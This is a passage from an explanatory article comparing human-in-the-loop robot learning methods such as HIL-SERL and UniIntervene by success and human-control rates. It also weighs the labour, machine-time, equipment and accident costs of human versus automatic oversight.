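| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

AutoSERL did worse here than in its own paper, where it matched HIL-SERL. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, because AutoSERL was designed for tasks in which the robot already holds the object. On the two insertion tasks, which resemble those, it came within 5 percentage points of HIL-SERL and needed human control on less than 4% of steps. Its largest shortfall was on a task where the robot had to pick up a ring and move it (53.33% against 83.33%). In one attempt, the gripper closed on nothing, and AutoSERL guided the empty gripper along the demonstrated path without reopening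 it.

UniIntervene++ learns to choose between the agent's own policy, a correction towards a demonstration, and a task-specific program that can reopen the gripper and try again. It occasionally withholds help temporarily to test how well the agent performs alone. On the ring task, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%.

The system greatly reduced human control but not interruption, since a person or a program still overrode the agent on 56% of training steps, averaged over the five tasks. Some of the labour may have moved from the operator to whoever prepared the task program. When the researchers removed that program on two of the tasks, the agent never succeeded at either.

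The share of steps under human control is also a poor measure of how long someone has to be present. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person was in control for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But human takeover was still the safeguard against unsafe behaviour, and if that meant one person had to stand by throughout, the employer would pay for all 131 minutes.

### Costs beyond wages

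Waiting for a person also uses up machine time. At the Pong overseers' pace of 0.8 seconds per decision, a million steps would take more than nine days. Saunders and colleagues warn that slowing an environment this much might make learning impractically slow.

Resets add to labour costs even when nobody has to correct the robot's behaviour. In the Fleet-DAgger simulations, longer resets meant more idle robots and fewer completed tasks. Quick resets don't always help. On the cube task, the method that prioritised stuck robots mostly gave them more chances to drop the cube. A company therefore has to either pay for staff who are sometimes idle or accept that robots will sometimes wait for help.

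Automatic overseers need equipment of their own. UniIntervene runs a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters alongside the robot's policy, and UniIntervene++ must estimate where objects are before it can use its task program. None of these papers adds up computing, hardware and preparation time, so it is unclear how much the newer systems save in total.

The largest hidden cost may be a rare accident that nobody was called to prevent. Watching a robot for 10 million steps, at ten steps a second, would take 278 hours and cost about $11,000 at an assumed $40 an hour. A program that calls a person only when it detects danger would reduce that cost, but if the robot meets 100 dangerous situations and the program misses 1% of them, one accident is likely. The program is still the better choice if the accident only knocks over a bottle, but if it destroys a $20,000 arm, the company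 loses more than it would have spent on constant watching by a person who missed nothing.
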